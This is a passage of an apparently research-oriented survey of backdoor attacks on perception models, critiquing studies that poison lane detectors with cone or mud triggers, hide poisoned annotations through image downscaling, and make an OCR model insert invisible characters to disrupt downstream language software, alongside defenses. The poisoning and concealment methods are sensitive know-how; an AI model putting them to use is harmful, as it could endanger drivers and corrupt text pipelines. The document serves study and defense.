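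Mean average precision (mAP) over all classes can hide an attack on pedestrians. Chan and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, which has 80 object classes, to miss people who carried the trigger. Average precision for people was 56.8% on clean images and 11.2% on triggered ones, but mAP over all classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%. Anyone checking a pedestrian detector should therefore ask for the average precision for people alone.

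The *miss rate* is the number of pedestrians the detector fails to find divided by the number in the annotation. It depends on the confidence threshold, so testers need to fix the threshold or average over several settings. A high miss rate doesn't show that the trigger caused the misses, because detectors also miss small or half-hidden people in ordinary images.

Chan and colleagues count the boxes that vanish because of the trigger, including those whose confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it, and divide by the number of annotated objects of the target class. Suppose 100 pedestrians each carry a trigger. A backdoored detector finds 85 of them without the triggers, but only 25 of those 85 with the triggers. Sixty boxes have vanished, so the success rate is 60%. For the same result, dividing by the 85 people the detector originally found would give 71%, and the miss rate with the triggers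 is 75%.

Testing a clean detector shows the difference between counting vanished boxes and measuring the miss rate. Suppose it finds 85 of 100 people without the triggers and 82 of those 85 with them. Its score for vanished boxes is 3%, but its miss rate is 18%. Chan and colleagues ran clean detectors on their triggered images and found success rates below 5%, so their patches were not simply hiding the people behind them.

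For invented objects, they divide the number of false boxes on triggers by the number of triggers. A clean model should score close to zero on a small chessboard pattern, though it could also put boxes on a trigger that looked like a person. They also report average precision against annotations that include the invented person, which is harder to interpret. If an image contains four real people and one invented one, a clean detector that finds the four real people already has 80% recall on the attacker's annotations.

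### Controls that any study should report

Three controls would resolve most of these doubts: testing a clean model on triggered inputs, testing the backdoored model on harmless objects that resemble the trigger, and repeating the training. The table shows which of these appear in each study's main text.

| Study | Clean model on triggered inputs | Harmless lookalikes | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
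| Han and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liao and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Conti and colleagues | Yes | No | Three runs per setting |
| Sun and colleagues | For evasion only | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues | For vanished objects | No | No |

The clean model should have the same design and training data as the backdoored one, apart from the poisoned samples, and testers should use the same code to score both models against the attacker's intended output. This requires at most one extra training run, and usually none, because researchers already train a clean model to compare accuracy on ordinary images.

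Testers can find out what the model has learned to respond to by showing it lookalikes, inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it. Han and colleagues state that their backdoor activates only when one cone stands, the other lies beside it, and both are in the right place. To test that, they could have shown the model two standing cones, a single fallen cone, and the correct pair on the wrong side of the road. Testers could use specks of dust beside a letter for OCR and T-shirts with other prints for a pedestrian detector. For re-identification, they could alter the pixels by the same amount as the trigger does, but at random.

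A backdoor that responds to lookalikes of its trigger is less secret than its designers intended, because ordinary testing may set it off. It may also be more dangerous, since it can activate without an attacker. This matters especially for BadLANE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to respond to mud of almost any shape. They show that mud patterns absent from training activate it, but they do not show how much ordinary dirt on a road or lens would shift the predicted lanes.

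Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so researchers should train several and report the average and spread of their results, not just the best one. Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't show how much results vary between models. Zhang and colleagues drove a small robot car 20 times in each condition. In one comparison, the car left its lane in 95% of drives with mud stickers on the road and 5% without. Nineteen successes in 20 drives are compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99%, and that range applies only to the one model in the car.

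## Lane detection

Most of the evidence on lane-detection backdoors comes from three studies. In 2022, Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced the cones with mud, because a fixed object looks different as a car approaches it. In 2025, Liao and colleagues used an image generator to paint mud or cones into the training pictures so that they looked natural. All three groups could move the detected lanes in stored images. Each group also tested real objects, but there is much less evidence about real cars, because none counted how often a full-size car left its lane.

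### Four kinds of detector, one set of annotations

Han and colleagues attacked one detector from each of four common families:

- SCNN uses *segmentation*. It estimates how likely each pixel is to lie on a lane boundary, and software then picks the likeliest pixels row by row. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses a detector of this type.
- LaneATT uses *anchors*, a stock of preset lines. It decides which of them match a real boundary and then corrects their positions.
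- UltraFast uses *row-wise classification*. It divides each row of the image into cells and picks the cell most likely to contain the boundary. This is fast, but the number of lanes it can find is fixed.
- PolyLaneNet fits *polynomial curves*. It outputs a few coefficients for each boundary, which takes little computing power but costs some accuracy. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses this approach.

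These detectors work differently, but their developers all start from the same annotation, a list of points along each boundary. Suppose a boundary crosses row 400 of an image at column 500, and the attacker moves the annotated point to column 560. For a segmentation model, the training software now marks the pixels around column 560 as lane. For a row-wise model, the cell containing column 560 becomes the correct answer. An anchor model learns a correction that is off by 60 pixels, and training pushes a polynomial model towards a curve through the false point. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's software converts the annotation, because the point is wrong before the conversion.

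Some newer detectors look for scattered key points and join them into lanes. Han and colleagues did not test this type, but its developers use the same kind of annotation, so there is no obvious reason for it to be immune.

However, some families are easier to attack than others. In Han and colleagues' main experiment, the attack changed UltraFast's output least. Liao and colleagues found a larger difference between two anchor-based detectors, LaneATT and ADNet. ADNet, which predicts its anchors' starting points and directions, resisted most attacks much better than LaneATT. Liao and colleagues did not establish whether this design is the reason.

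### The four false outputs

Liao and colleagues use all of Zhang and colleagues' four errors except straightening. The attacker teaches the model each error by changing the annotations of the poisoned samples:

- In a *disappearance* attack, the attacker deletes every lane from the annotation.
- In a *straightening* attack, the attacker replaces each curved boundary with a straight one.
- In a *rotation* attack, the attacker keeps the start of each boundary in place and turns the rest about it. On a line that runs straight up the image, a point h pixels above the start moves sideways by h × tan α, where α is the angle of rotation. At 300 pixels, the 4.5° that Zhang and colleagues used moves the point by 24 pixels, and the 9° that Liao and colleagues used moves it by 48.
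- In an *offset* attack, the attacker moves every point sideways by the same number of pixels, so (x, y) becomes (x + 60, y) in both studies.

Perspective makes the offset attack more serious than it sounds, because each pixel covers a greater width of road at greater distances. With a 60° field of view and TuSimple's image width of 1,280 pixels, a 60-pixel shift corresponds to an angle of about 3° at the camera. That puts the boundary about half a metre out of place 10 metres ahead of the car, and more than two metres out of place at 40 metres. A steering system that aims for the centre of the lane 20 metres ahead would settle about 1.1 metres off centre, which is enough to put a typical car across the line in a motorway lane.

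Han and colleagues' attack doesn't fit neatly into this list. To make the car turn the wrong way, they redrew a boundary so that the lane veered left, or replaced a right-hand bend with a left-hand one.

### Two traffic cones as a trigger

Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one fallen close beside it, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Cones are ordinary on a road, so they are unlikely to make a developer or passenger suspicious, but this exact arrangement is rare enough to keep the backdoor from activating by accident. Han and colleagues edited the cones into between 20 and 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images, changed the lane annotations in those images, and trained each detector with its default settings.

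The table gives the average rotation angle, in degrees, on images with the cones. The rotation angle is the angle in the image between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lanes.

| Detector | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
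| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Poisoning 20 images, or 0.55% of the training set, did nearly as much damage as poisoning 100 on three of the detectors. The extra images made the attack much stronger only on UltraFast. Differences of about a degree mean little, because Han and colleagues report a single figure for each setting. The attack on LaneATT, for example, scored slightly higher with 80 poisoned images than with 100.

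The backdoored models still worked well on ordinary images, where their average angles stayed between 0.5° and 2.8°. PolyLaneNet's accuracy fell by two percentage points with 100 poisoned images, while LaneATT and UltraFast stayed within half a point of their clean versions. The usual tests would have given a developer no reason to reject these models.

An angle in the image differs from a steering angle. In the earlier example, where the destination moved 200 pixels to the left, the rotation angle was 27°, but with the same 60° camera, the destination's direction from the car would change by only about 10°. The table therefore does not show that the car would turn by 25°, though an error of about 10° is still dangerous at speed.

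Han and colleagues also used only 50 test images, each with and without the cones, although TuSimple has 2,782. The example they print shows angles of 31° to 39° for the four models, well above the averages, so the effect evidently varied from image to image, but they do not report by how much.

No table in the paper accounts for the 96% success rate in the introduction, either. In the appendix, the researchers calculate a success rate by counting the images in which lane accuracy falls by more than a chosen fraction, and describe the results as very low for every model. They argue that this measure is unfair because the attack affects only the lane the car is in, while the calculation covers every lane boundary in the image.

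Their accuracy figures support that argument. SCNN placed 94.4% of lane points correctly on clean images and 70.5% on images with the cones. If a typical image has four boundaries and the attack completely misplaces one of them, accuracy should fall by a quarter, to 70.8%. So the model probably did what the attacker wanted on most images, even though three-quarters of its output barely changed. The 96% might be a count by eye, since 48 of 50 test images is exactly 96%. If so, the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

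### How shrinking an image can make its annotation wrong

A reviewer who opens one of these poisoned samples can see that the annotated boundary doesn't follow the painted line. Han and colleagues' second method hides this mismatch until the training software shrinks the image.

The simplest way to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel from each block of 16 and discard the other 15. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can therefore control the whole small picture while leaving about 94% of the large one unchanged. Common scaling functions blend several neighbouring pixels, but some still give certain pixels far more weight than others.

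Han and colleagues add the cones to a photograph of a left-hand bend and hide it inside a photograph of a right-hand bend. A reviewer who looks at the full-size image sees a right-hand bend with no cones and a correct annotation. When the image is shrunk, it shows the left-hand bend with cones, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. The model learns from this mismatch that cones mean the lane bends the other way.

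They selected 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends for this experiment and trained models to make the error in each direction. With the cones present, the average angles ranged from 21.3° to 34.9°, compared with 0.7° to 4.3° for clean models. Some of these angles are larger than in the first experiment, but the attacker was also aiming for a larger error, a complete reversal of the bend, so the difference doesn't show that hidden poisoning is the stronger method.

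The angles are good evidence that the shrunken images plant a backdoor, but weaker evidence that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the full-size images, because that depends on how far the software shrinks them. PolyLaneNet reduces TuSimple's 1,280 by 720 pixel images to a quarter of their width and height, which leaves plenty of room to hide another picture. Han and colleagues use that size in the example they analyse in detail.

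LaneATT only halves the width and height of an image. At exactly half size, its bicubic function gives every original pixel a substantial weight, so almost no pixels are free to show the innocent picture. An image that shrinks to a left-hand bend should therefore look like one before shrinking, or like a blurred mixture of the two roads. Han and colleagues do not report showing the altered images to human reviewers. Their method is most convincing for software that shrinks images a lot, so someone assessing a lane detector should find out how much its training pipeline shrinks them.

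### Mud instead of cones

As a car approaches the cones, they grow larger in the camera image, move towards its edge and change shape with the angle of view. Shadow, rain and evening light change their colour. A model that has learned one arrangement of pixels may respond to the cones at one distance but not a moment later. Han and colleagues show images in which their cones trigger the backdoor from several distances, but they do not measure how often this happens.

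Zhang and colleagues' BadLANE uses a trigger with no particular shape. They scatter mud-coloured pixels over part of the image, so the model has to learn the colour and texture rather than an outline. A splash of mud still has that colour and texture when it is larger, nearer or seen from the side. They also train small generators that produce versions of the trigger for different light and weather.

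This worked well in their digital tests, where BadLANE beat the two-cone attack on LaneATT by about 22 percentage points. Across all comparisons, they report an average lead of about 25 percentage points over earlier methods. Part of that lead comes from weak baselines, since some of the earlier attacks probably did no better than a model without a backdoor.

Liao and colleagues later retested both methods but did not systematically vary the viewpoint or the weather. The table gives the percentage success rates on TuSimple, averaged over the offset and disappearance attacks. DBALD is their own method.

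| Detector | Han and colleagues' fixed trigger | BadLANE | DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.8 |
| ADNet | 59.8 | 63.3 | 80.7 |
| SCNN | 92.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| RESA | 92.3 | 91.8 | 95.4 |

Under these conditions, shapeless mud was no better than a fixed trigger on three of the four detectors. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, and suggests that BadLANE's advantage comes from coping with change, as they intended, rather than from being a stronger trigger in general. A test on unaltered stored images can therefore make a fragile backdoor look as dangerous as a robust one.

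### Triggers painted by an image generator

Liao and colleagues, who presented DBALD at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, thought that earlier triggers looked pasted on and that their fixed or random positions might put them where the model's attention is low.

DBALD first chooses where to put the trigger. The attacker takes a trained detector of the same type as the victim's and calculates how strongly each pixel of an image influences the detector's error, which gives a map of sensitive areas. The map depends on the attack, because the pixels that affect whether the model finds a lane are not always the ones that affect where it places the lane. The method then selects the most sensitive patch of road.

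Next, an image generator adds mud or a cone to that patch. Generators often damage the area around an edit, and a bent lane marking or half a car would reveal that the sample was poisoned. Liao and colleagues therefore penalise the generator for changing the lane markings or the surrounding scene.

Choosing the position helped slightly. On CULane, the larger and more varied of their two collections, it raised the success rate against LaneATT by an average of 3.2 percentage points over random placement. For RESA, a segmentation detector, their table gives an average gain of 6.1 points, slightly less than the 6.8 they claim in the text. The offset attack on RESA scored 69.4% with random placement, 76.9% with RESA's own map and 71.5% with LaneATT's map, so most of the gain disappears if the attacker guesses the wrong model.

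#### CULane and TuSimple

TuSimple consists of motorway images, most with clear markings. CULane includes city streets with traffic, junctions and pedestrians. Liao and colleagues conclude from the lower success rates on CULane that it is harder to attack. To illustrate the contrast, their text mistakenly gives BadLANE's score on TuSimple with LaneATT as 90.84%. In their table, that is DBALD's score, and BadLANE's is 89.51%. DBALD therefore led BadLANE by only 1.3 points in that test.

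The averages for the two collections are not directly comparable either, because the CULane figures include the rotation attack and the TuSimple figures don't. The next table compares the offset attack alone, in percentages, and includes each clean model's accuracy on ordinary images. That accuracy is roughly the highest score an offset attack can reach, because a detector that places only 75% of true lane points correctly is unlikely to place many more of the false ones where the attacker wants them.

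| Detector | CULane: clean accuracy | CULane: BadLANE | CULane: DBALD | TuSimple: clean accuracy | TuSimple: BadLANE | TuSimple: DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0 | 54.2 | 74.2 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| ADNet | 85.5 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 96.9 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
| SCNN | 69.8 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 91.3 |
| RESA | 79.0 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 94.3 |

DBALD scores lower on CULane mostly because the detectors find lanes less accurately there. It came within about two points of the practical maximum on LaneATT, SCNN and RESA, so city streets don't seem to protect a detector from this attack. BadLANE had trouble on CULane, especially against LaneATT, where it scored more than 20 points below the maximum.

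The disappearance attack on CULane is harder to judge. Liao and colleagues compared five attacks on SCNN, including one that uses a plain white square in the corner of the image, and each made 72% to 76% of lanes vanish. The methods may all work equally well on this detector, or SCNN may miss many of these lanes even without a backdoor. Running a clean SCNN on the same images would settle the question.

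#### Amount of poison, size and light

Liao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for the offset attack on CULane. As with the cones, a small share of poisoned images produced most of the effect. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack scored 64.3% on LaneATT and 68.2% on RESA. At 10%, the scores were 74.2% and 76.9%. Most of that improvement had come by 3%, and both scores fell slightly at 15%.

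They describe the 1% set as 177 images, which implies a training set of about 17,700. CULane has some 88,000 training images, so they may have used only a fifth of it. The size of the training set affects any estimate of how many images a malicious supplier would need to contribute.

The size of the trigger made a bigger difference. On LaneATT, the attack scored 74.2% with a mud patch 40 pixels square and 32.2% with one 10 pixels square. A real patch of mud looks small from far away, so the backdoor may not activate until the car is fairly close. The 32.2% is also lower than any offset score in the main comparison, so a clean model may score nearer 30% on this test than the 47% those results suggest.

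Darkness weakened the mud trigger more than shadow or bright light did. On LaneATT, its success rate fell from 74.5% in normal conditions to 67.4% at night. Cones worked better than mud at night on all four detectors, by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, probably because they are easier to see.

### Real cones, real mud and real cameras

Han and colleagues tested their attack on a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one demonstration, the unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This shows that real cones can activate a backdoor learned from edited pictures, and that the false lanes can affect the steering. But they do not say how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the demonstrations don't establish a success rate.

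Zhang and colleagues provide the best-controlled driving test. Their backdoored Jetbot, a small robot car, made 180 runs at 1 km/h, some on a clean road. It left its lane in 95% of the runs with mud stickers on the road but rarely on the clean road, so it could normally keep its lane. However, the clean-road runs don't show whether mud would also make a robot without a backdoor leave its lane.

Other work suggests that this second effect is real but too small to explain the result. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven lane detectors without backdoors on simulated roads with shadows, reflections, obstructions and damaged surfaces. Several of the researchers also worked on BadLANE. Damaged road surfaces lowered the detectors' accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points and shadows by 7.2. The most severe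 versions of all the effects together lowered it by 19 points. A clean detector that loses a few points of accuracy probably wouldn't leave its lane in 95% of runs. But the worst cases are serious enough that a physical test should always include a clean model driving past the same trigger.

Liao and colleagues' physical test has the most realistic setting and the weakest controls. They photographed two kinds of cone in four closed-road environments, by day and by night, and ran a backdoored LaneATT model on the photographs. When they edited rain, blur or partial obstruction into the 100 cone photographs, the offset attack's success rate dropped from 57% to between 45% and 49%. The success rate was 62% on a separate set of 50 photographs with real mud.

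If these figures are shares of images, the samples are compatible with true rates of about 47% to 67% for cones and 47% to 75% for mud, so they don't show that either trigger is better. Liao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to not having retrained the model on these roads. That is plausible, but a detector makes more mistakes on unfamiliar roads even without a backdoor. They print some examples without the trigger but do not report how often the model misplaced the lanes in such pictures. The safest reading is that the backdoor sometimes works with real objects, but nobody has properly measured how often.

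### From a false lane to a car leaving its lane

A single false detection rarely moves a car far, because driver-assistance software typically combines many successive images and the steering takes time to respond. The error takes the car out of its lane only if it continues in the same direction for long enough before something corrects it.

Research on evasion attacks has a useful standard for judging whether an attack succeeds. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes simulations in which lane detectors controlled a car through OpenPilot's steering software. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car more than 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react. A car 2.13 metres wide that moved that far from the centre of a 3.6-metre lane would just touch the line. The researchers compared each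 drive with the same drive without the attack, so ordinary steering errors didn't count.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 69 metres in 2.5 seconds, so it needs to head only 0.6° off course to drift 0.735 metres in that time. The backdoors in all three studies cause much larger errors than this, so the main uncertainty is how long the errors last.

The faster a vehicle passes the cones, the less time it has to follow the false lane. Suppose the cones activate the backdoor while they are between 40 and 10 metres ahead. A car at 100 km/h covers those 30 metres in about 1.1 seconds, less than half the time allowed in the simulations. At the Jetbot's speed of 1 km/h, it would take 108 seconds. Mud on the camera lens avoids this limit because it stays in view for the whole journey, but someone has to put it there.

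Safety researchers also consider how long an error lasts when they evaluate lane detection. The metric in *LSM* (2024) penalizes a detector for a sideways error only if the error continues for a minimum distance along the road. None of the backdoor studies reports how many consecutive images a trigger affects, although researchers could measure this from video without driving a car.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much effort it can take to keep control of a victim's car. It presents an evasion attack on a complete camera-based driving system. An attacker's car drives in front of the victim and changes the picture on a rear-mounted screen according to how the victim responds. In simulation, the attack diverted the victim to a destination of the attacker's choice on 34 of 39 routes. It had to keep adjusting the picture because the victim kept replanning its route and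 could recover from a brief error. A cone used as a backdoor trigger can't adjust to what the car does, but a lane-backdoor attacker usually wants only a brief departure from the lane, which takes much less control than a long diversion.

The consequences also depend on what the car uses lane detection for. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* identifies two main uses. In automated lane centring, as in Tesla's Autopilot, the detected lanes help steer the car directly. A lane backdoor is most dangerous here, and the main safeguard is the driver, who is supposed to supervise. The other use is making detailed road maps. A trigger beside the road during a mapping drive could put a false lane into the map, unless the mapmakers compare several drives or check the map by hand. The three backdoor studies do not test this.

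More highly automated cars may not need the camera's lane detection to locate themselves, because they combine several sensors with a map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using lane detection to check this position estimate. If the two differ for long enough, the car raises an alarm and tries to stop within its lane. This check could also expose a lane detection backdoor, since the false lanes would not match the map. But the car might wrongly treat its position estimate as the faulty one and make an unnecessary emergency stop, guided by the false lanes. An assessment of such a car should establish which source it relies on when the two conflict.

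Work in 2026 has begun to move from lane detectors to other parts of the driving system. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) examines backdoors in semantic segmentation, a technique that labels every pixel in a scene and that SCNN and RESA also use. It describes an attacker who sticks a small printed pattern on the road or on a particular object, such as the back of a red car. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and text in another language to trigger backdoors in models that interpret both images and language.

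*BadDreamer* (2026) targets models that predict the next few seconds of video, which the car uses to plan its path. The trigger is a delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned training clips, the rider appears in the opening frames but is missing from the frames that follow, so the model learns to predict a clear road. A car without a separate lane detector can therefore be vulnerable to the same kind of poisoning, and testing only its lane output could miss the attack.

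## Optical character recognition

Much less evidence exists on backdoors in OCR than in lane detection. The evidence for printed text comes almost entirely from Conti and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which a small patch made an OCR model add an invisible character to its output. The two papers they cite as earlier OCR backdoors actually describe evasion attacks.

### From a line of pixels to a string

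Conti and colleagues attacked Calamari, an open-source program that reads one line of text at a time. Wick, Reul and Puppe describe the program in *Calamari* (2018). It converts the line to greyscale and scales it to 48 pixels high. Convolutional layers detect local shapes such as strokes and curves, and pooling layers shrink the result to a quarter of its width. A recurrent layer then processes the line in both directions, so the reading at each position depends on the letters around it. The model gives a probability at every position to each character in its alphabet, which had 87 entries for modern English print.

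A letter usually covers several positions, and the annotation doesn't record where each letter begins. *Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) handles this by adding a "blank" to the alphabet, meaning "no character here". The simplest way to produce text is to take the most likely entry at each position, merge neighbouring repeats and then delete the blanks. In an example from *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018), the sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat".

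Many sequences reduce to the same text, so training adds up their probabilities:

p(text | image) = sum, over all sequences that reduce to the text, of the product of their probabilities at each position

Suppose an image has two positions, and at each one the model gives "a" a probability of 60% and blank 40%. Three sequences reduce to "a": "a" twice (36%), "a" then blank (24%), and blank then "a" (24%). The text "a" therefore has a total probability of 84%. Training adjusts the model to raise the total probability of the annotated text.

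This process does not fix the length of the output. The model changes a letter when the wrong character is the most likely one. It drops a letter when blank is most likely across the letter's whole width, or when no blank separates a double letter, which turns "letter" into "leter". It adds a character when an extra one is most likely at even a single position. A line usually has room for extra characters, because lines in Wick and colleagues' English training set averaged 973 pixels and 48 characters, or about five output positions per character.

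### The 60 models

Conti and colleagues poisoned samples from their set of 5,000 Shakespeare lines by placing a small patch at the letter "a" and adding a zero-width character after that letter in the annotation. The patch was grey or coloured, and was either on top of the letter or just to its right. They trained three models for each combination of these four triggers and five poisoning rates (0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%). Of the 60 models, 12 had no poisoned data and 48 could contain a backdoor.

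This counts as clean-annotation poisoning because a person who compares the image with the text sees no mistake. However, a program can find the extra character immediately by searching the annotations.

Success rose with the poisoning rate. Conti and colleagues conclude that it exceeded 80% with 40% of samples poisoned and reached 90% above 60%, but they trained no models at 40% or 60%. The 80% figure must be an estimate from the results at 20% and 50%. The 90% figure can only come from the 12 models trained entirely on poisoned data, the only ones above 60%. Both figures also appear to use the combined score, on which a model without a backdoor gets about 50%.

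The fully poisoned models may not have a true backdoor. If every "a" in their training lines carried the patch, they never saw an unpatched "a" with an ordinary annotation, and they could have learned to add the invisible character after every "a", patched or not. Conti and colleagues don't state whether they patched every "a" in a line, and the combined score would not reveal the problem. Counting the invisible characters that these models add to clean text would show whether it occurred. The models trained at 50% are better evidence of a real backdoor because half of their training lines had no trigger.

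Conti and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack does not harm the reading of other text. In their results, accuracy on clean text fell slightly as the poisoning rate rose, and the character error rate stayed below 20 (presumably per cent) for every model. That limit is very loose, because a 20% error rate, with errors spread evenly, would leave only about a third of five-letter words intact. Wick and colleagues' error rate on modern English print was 0.16% with a single model, although they trained on about 73,000 lines. Conti and colleagues' models were probably much better than 20% in most cases, but the reported limit doesn't show that a customer would have accepted them.

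Patches beside the letter worked better than patches on top of it, probably because they stand out against white paper. Patches on top are harder for a person to notice, so the attacker has to trade effectiveness against concealment. The attack worked less well on bold fonts and better on italic ones, which Conti and colleagues attribute to thick strokes interfering with the patch. The explanation is reasonable, but they show results for only four fonts, two chosen as weak and two as resilient. Colour probably matters less than it seems, because the model received only differences in brightness if Conti and colleagues kept Calamari's standard greyscale conversion.

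Conti and colleagues ran all of these tests digitally, without printing and scanning a page. They don't give the patch's size, but mention three by three pixels as an example of an image trigger. At 300 dots per inch, a common setting for office scanners, such a patch would be about a quarter of a millimetre wide. It might be lost in printing and scanning, and a speck of dust could look much the same. An attacker who submits a PDF or an image file avoids these problems.

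### One word through the pipeline

The OCR backdoor is meant to cause harm after the OCR has finished, when language software processes the extracted text. Pajola and Conti (2021) had already shown in *Fall of Giants* that invisible characters can disrupt such software, and the backdoor inserts those characters into text read from images.

If an attacker submits the paper's example sentence, "I hate this album", as an image with the patch beside the "a" in "hate", the backdoored reader outputs five characters for that word: h, a, an invisible joiner, t and e. A person checking the screen sees "hate", but a program that works with whole words won't find the five-character string in its vocabulary. The program then loses the word that made the sentence negative, either by discarding it, which leaves "I this album", or by replacing it with a placeholder for unknown words.

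A program that works letter by letter and discards unknown characters reads the word correctly. Pajola and Conti compared these designs on about 75,000 negative tweets. The table shows the percentage that each recurrent-network classifier wrongly labeled positive.

| Classifier design | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
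| Whole words, unknown ones discarded | 6.9 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| Whole words, unknown ones replaced by a placeholder | 6.3 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Letters, unknown ones discarded | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Letters, unknown ones replaced by a placeholder | 7.6 | 12.5 | 21.3 |

For the word-based designs, one invisible character did as much damage as many, so a single successful trigger in the right word could be enough. (The drop from 5.3% to 3.7% in the third row is odd, because discarding the invisible characters should give the classifier the original text.)

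Pajola and Conti also tested 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were affected, eight of them strongly, but some effects were small. With one invisible character per negative word, the median toxicity score from Google's Perspective fell only from 0.95 to 0.84.

Conti and colleagues never passed the output of a backdoored reader to any of this software. They infer the harm from the 2021 results, but their backdoor can't reproduce all of those. In the Google Translate demonstration, "I wanna kill you" has 16 characters and the altered version had 31, which means an invisible character was added in each of the 15 gaps. A backdoor that responds only to the letter "a" could add at most two, both in "wanna", and nobody has shown that two would change the translation.

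The commercial services also predate today's language models. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) cites evidence that these models still receive some invisible characters as distinct tokens, the units into which they divide text. A large model may well still understand "hate" with a single joiner in it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* examines a different danger, whole instructions written in invisible characters. One of its encodings uses 96 invisible characters for a 12-character instruction. Calamari has about five output positions per letter, so it cannot add that many at one patch. Newer document readers that write their output one token at a time don't have this limit.

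### Removing the invisible characters

A filter that deletes invisible characters from the OCR output would stop this particular attack. The visible text is already correct, so deleting them leaves the right string. Pajola and Conti tried this with a sentiment analyser, and its scores returned to their original distribution. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes the same defence for software that detects AI-written text, where it restored 97% of the altered documents byte for byte. *OCR4all* (2019) notes that Calamari has no post-processing of its own, so the owner has to put the filter between the OCR and the next program.

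The filter has to cover more than one character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters, of which 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Pajola and Conti's list has only 24. A filter should identify characters by code because their names can be misreported. Pajola and Conti call U+200C the zero-width joiner, but *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) correctly lists U+200C as the non-joiner and U+200D as the joiner, which is the character in Conti and colleagues' illustration.

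Deleting all invisible characters can damage legitimate text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Standard Persian spelling uses it. Tabs and line breaks are control characters too. An owner who processes only English invoices can delete almost all invisible characters other than tabs and line breaks, but one who processes Persian has to allow the non-joiner where the spelling requires it.

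Recording what the filter deletes is also useful. An OCR model should not output zero-width joiners when reading a printed English page, so repeated deletions of them suggest a problem with the model or its training data.

With a reader like Calamari, the owner can check for this backdoor by inspecting the model's alphabet before using it. Calamari can output only characters in that alphabet, so a zero-width joiner in an English model's alphabet is suspicious. Fine-tuning might also remove the backdoor by accident. Wick and colleagues describe how Calamari can drop characters that the new training text doesn't contain, unless the user chooses to keep them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoored model. The alphabet check is less useful for large language models, because their much bigger vocabularies often include invisible characters.

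None of this stops a backdoor that outputs a different kind of character. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" on screen but has a different code, and a filter for invisible characters would leave it in place. *Attacking Only Half the Data* uses a separate table of 47 substitutions for such look-alikes. If the backdoor changes a 3 to an 8 in an account number, no character filter will help, because both are ordinary digits. The owner then needs to check the content, for example with the check digits built into many account numbers, or get a second reading from an unrelated OCR program.

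### Two evasion attacks cited as backdoors

Conti and colleagues contrast their work with earlier OCR backdoors that turn a word into its opposite, citing Song and Shmatikov, as well as Chen and Xu's *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020). Both cited papers describe attacks on OCR models that were already trained, not backdoors. Both teams assumed full knowledge of the model's design and weights, and calculated changes to the image that would make it misread the text.

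Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR system. They found antonyms that look similar in print, then altered an image of one word until Tesseract read it as the other. They also made it misread dates, numbers and addresses in Hillary Clinton's emails. They do discuss poisoning, which may be why the attack is mistaken for a backdoor, but the poisoned model is a sentiment analyser trained on misread text. It has no hidden trigger, and its accuracy falls in general.

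Chen and Xu disguised their changes as watermarks, because scattered noise is conspicuous on white paper. They tested 158 pairs of original and target text on a Chinese OCR model and altered the apparent meaning of a page from a company's annual report. Some of their images also fooled Tesseract, although they had not designed the images for it. *FAWA* (2020) presents a faster version of the watermark attack, which also needs full knowledge of the model.

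Model owners need different defences against backdoors and evasion attacks. Checking the training data and the supplier does not protect against evasion attacks, because a cleanly trained model is just as exposed. However, an evasion attacker usually has to recalculate the changes for each piece of text. Song and Shmatikov point out that changes that turn "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because the model's output depends on the neighbouring letters. A backdoored model, by contrast, has learned to respond to the same patch in many different words.

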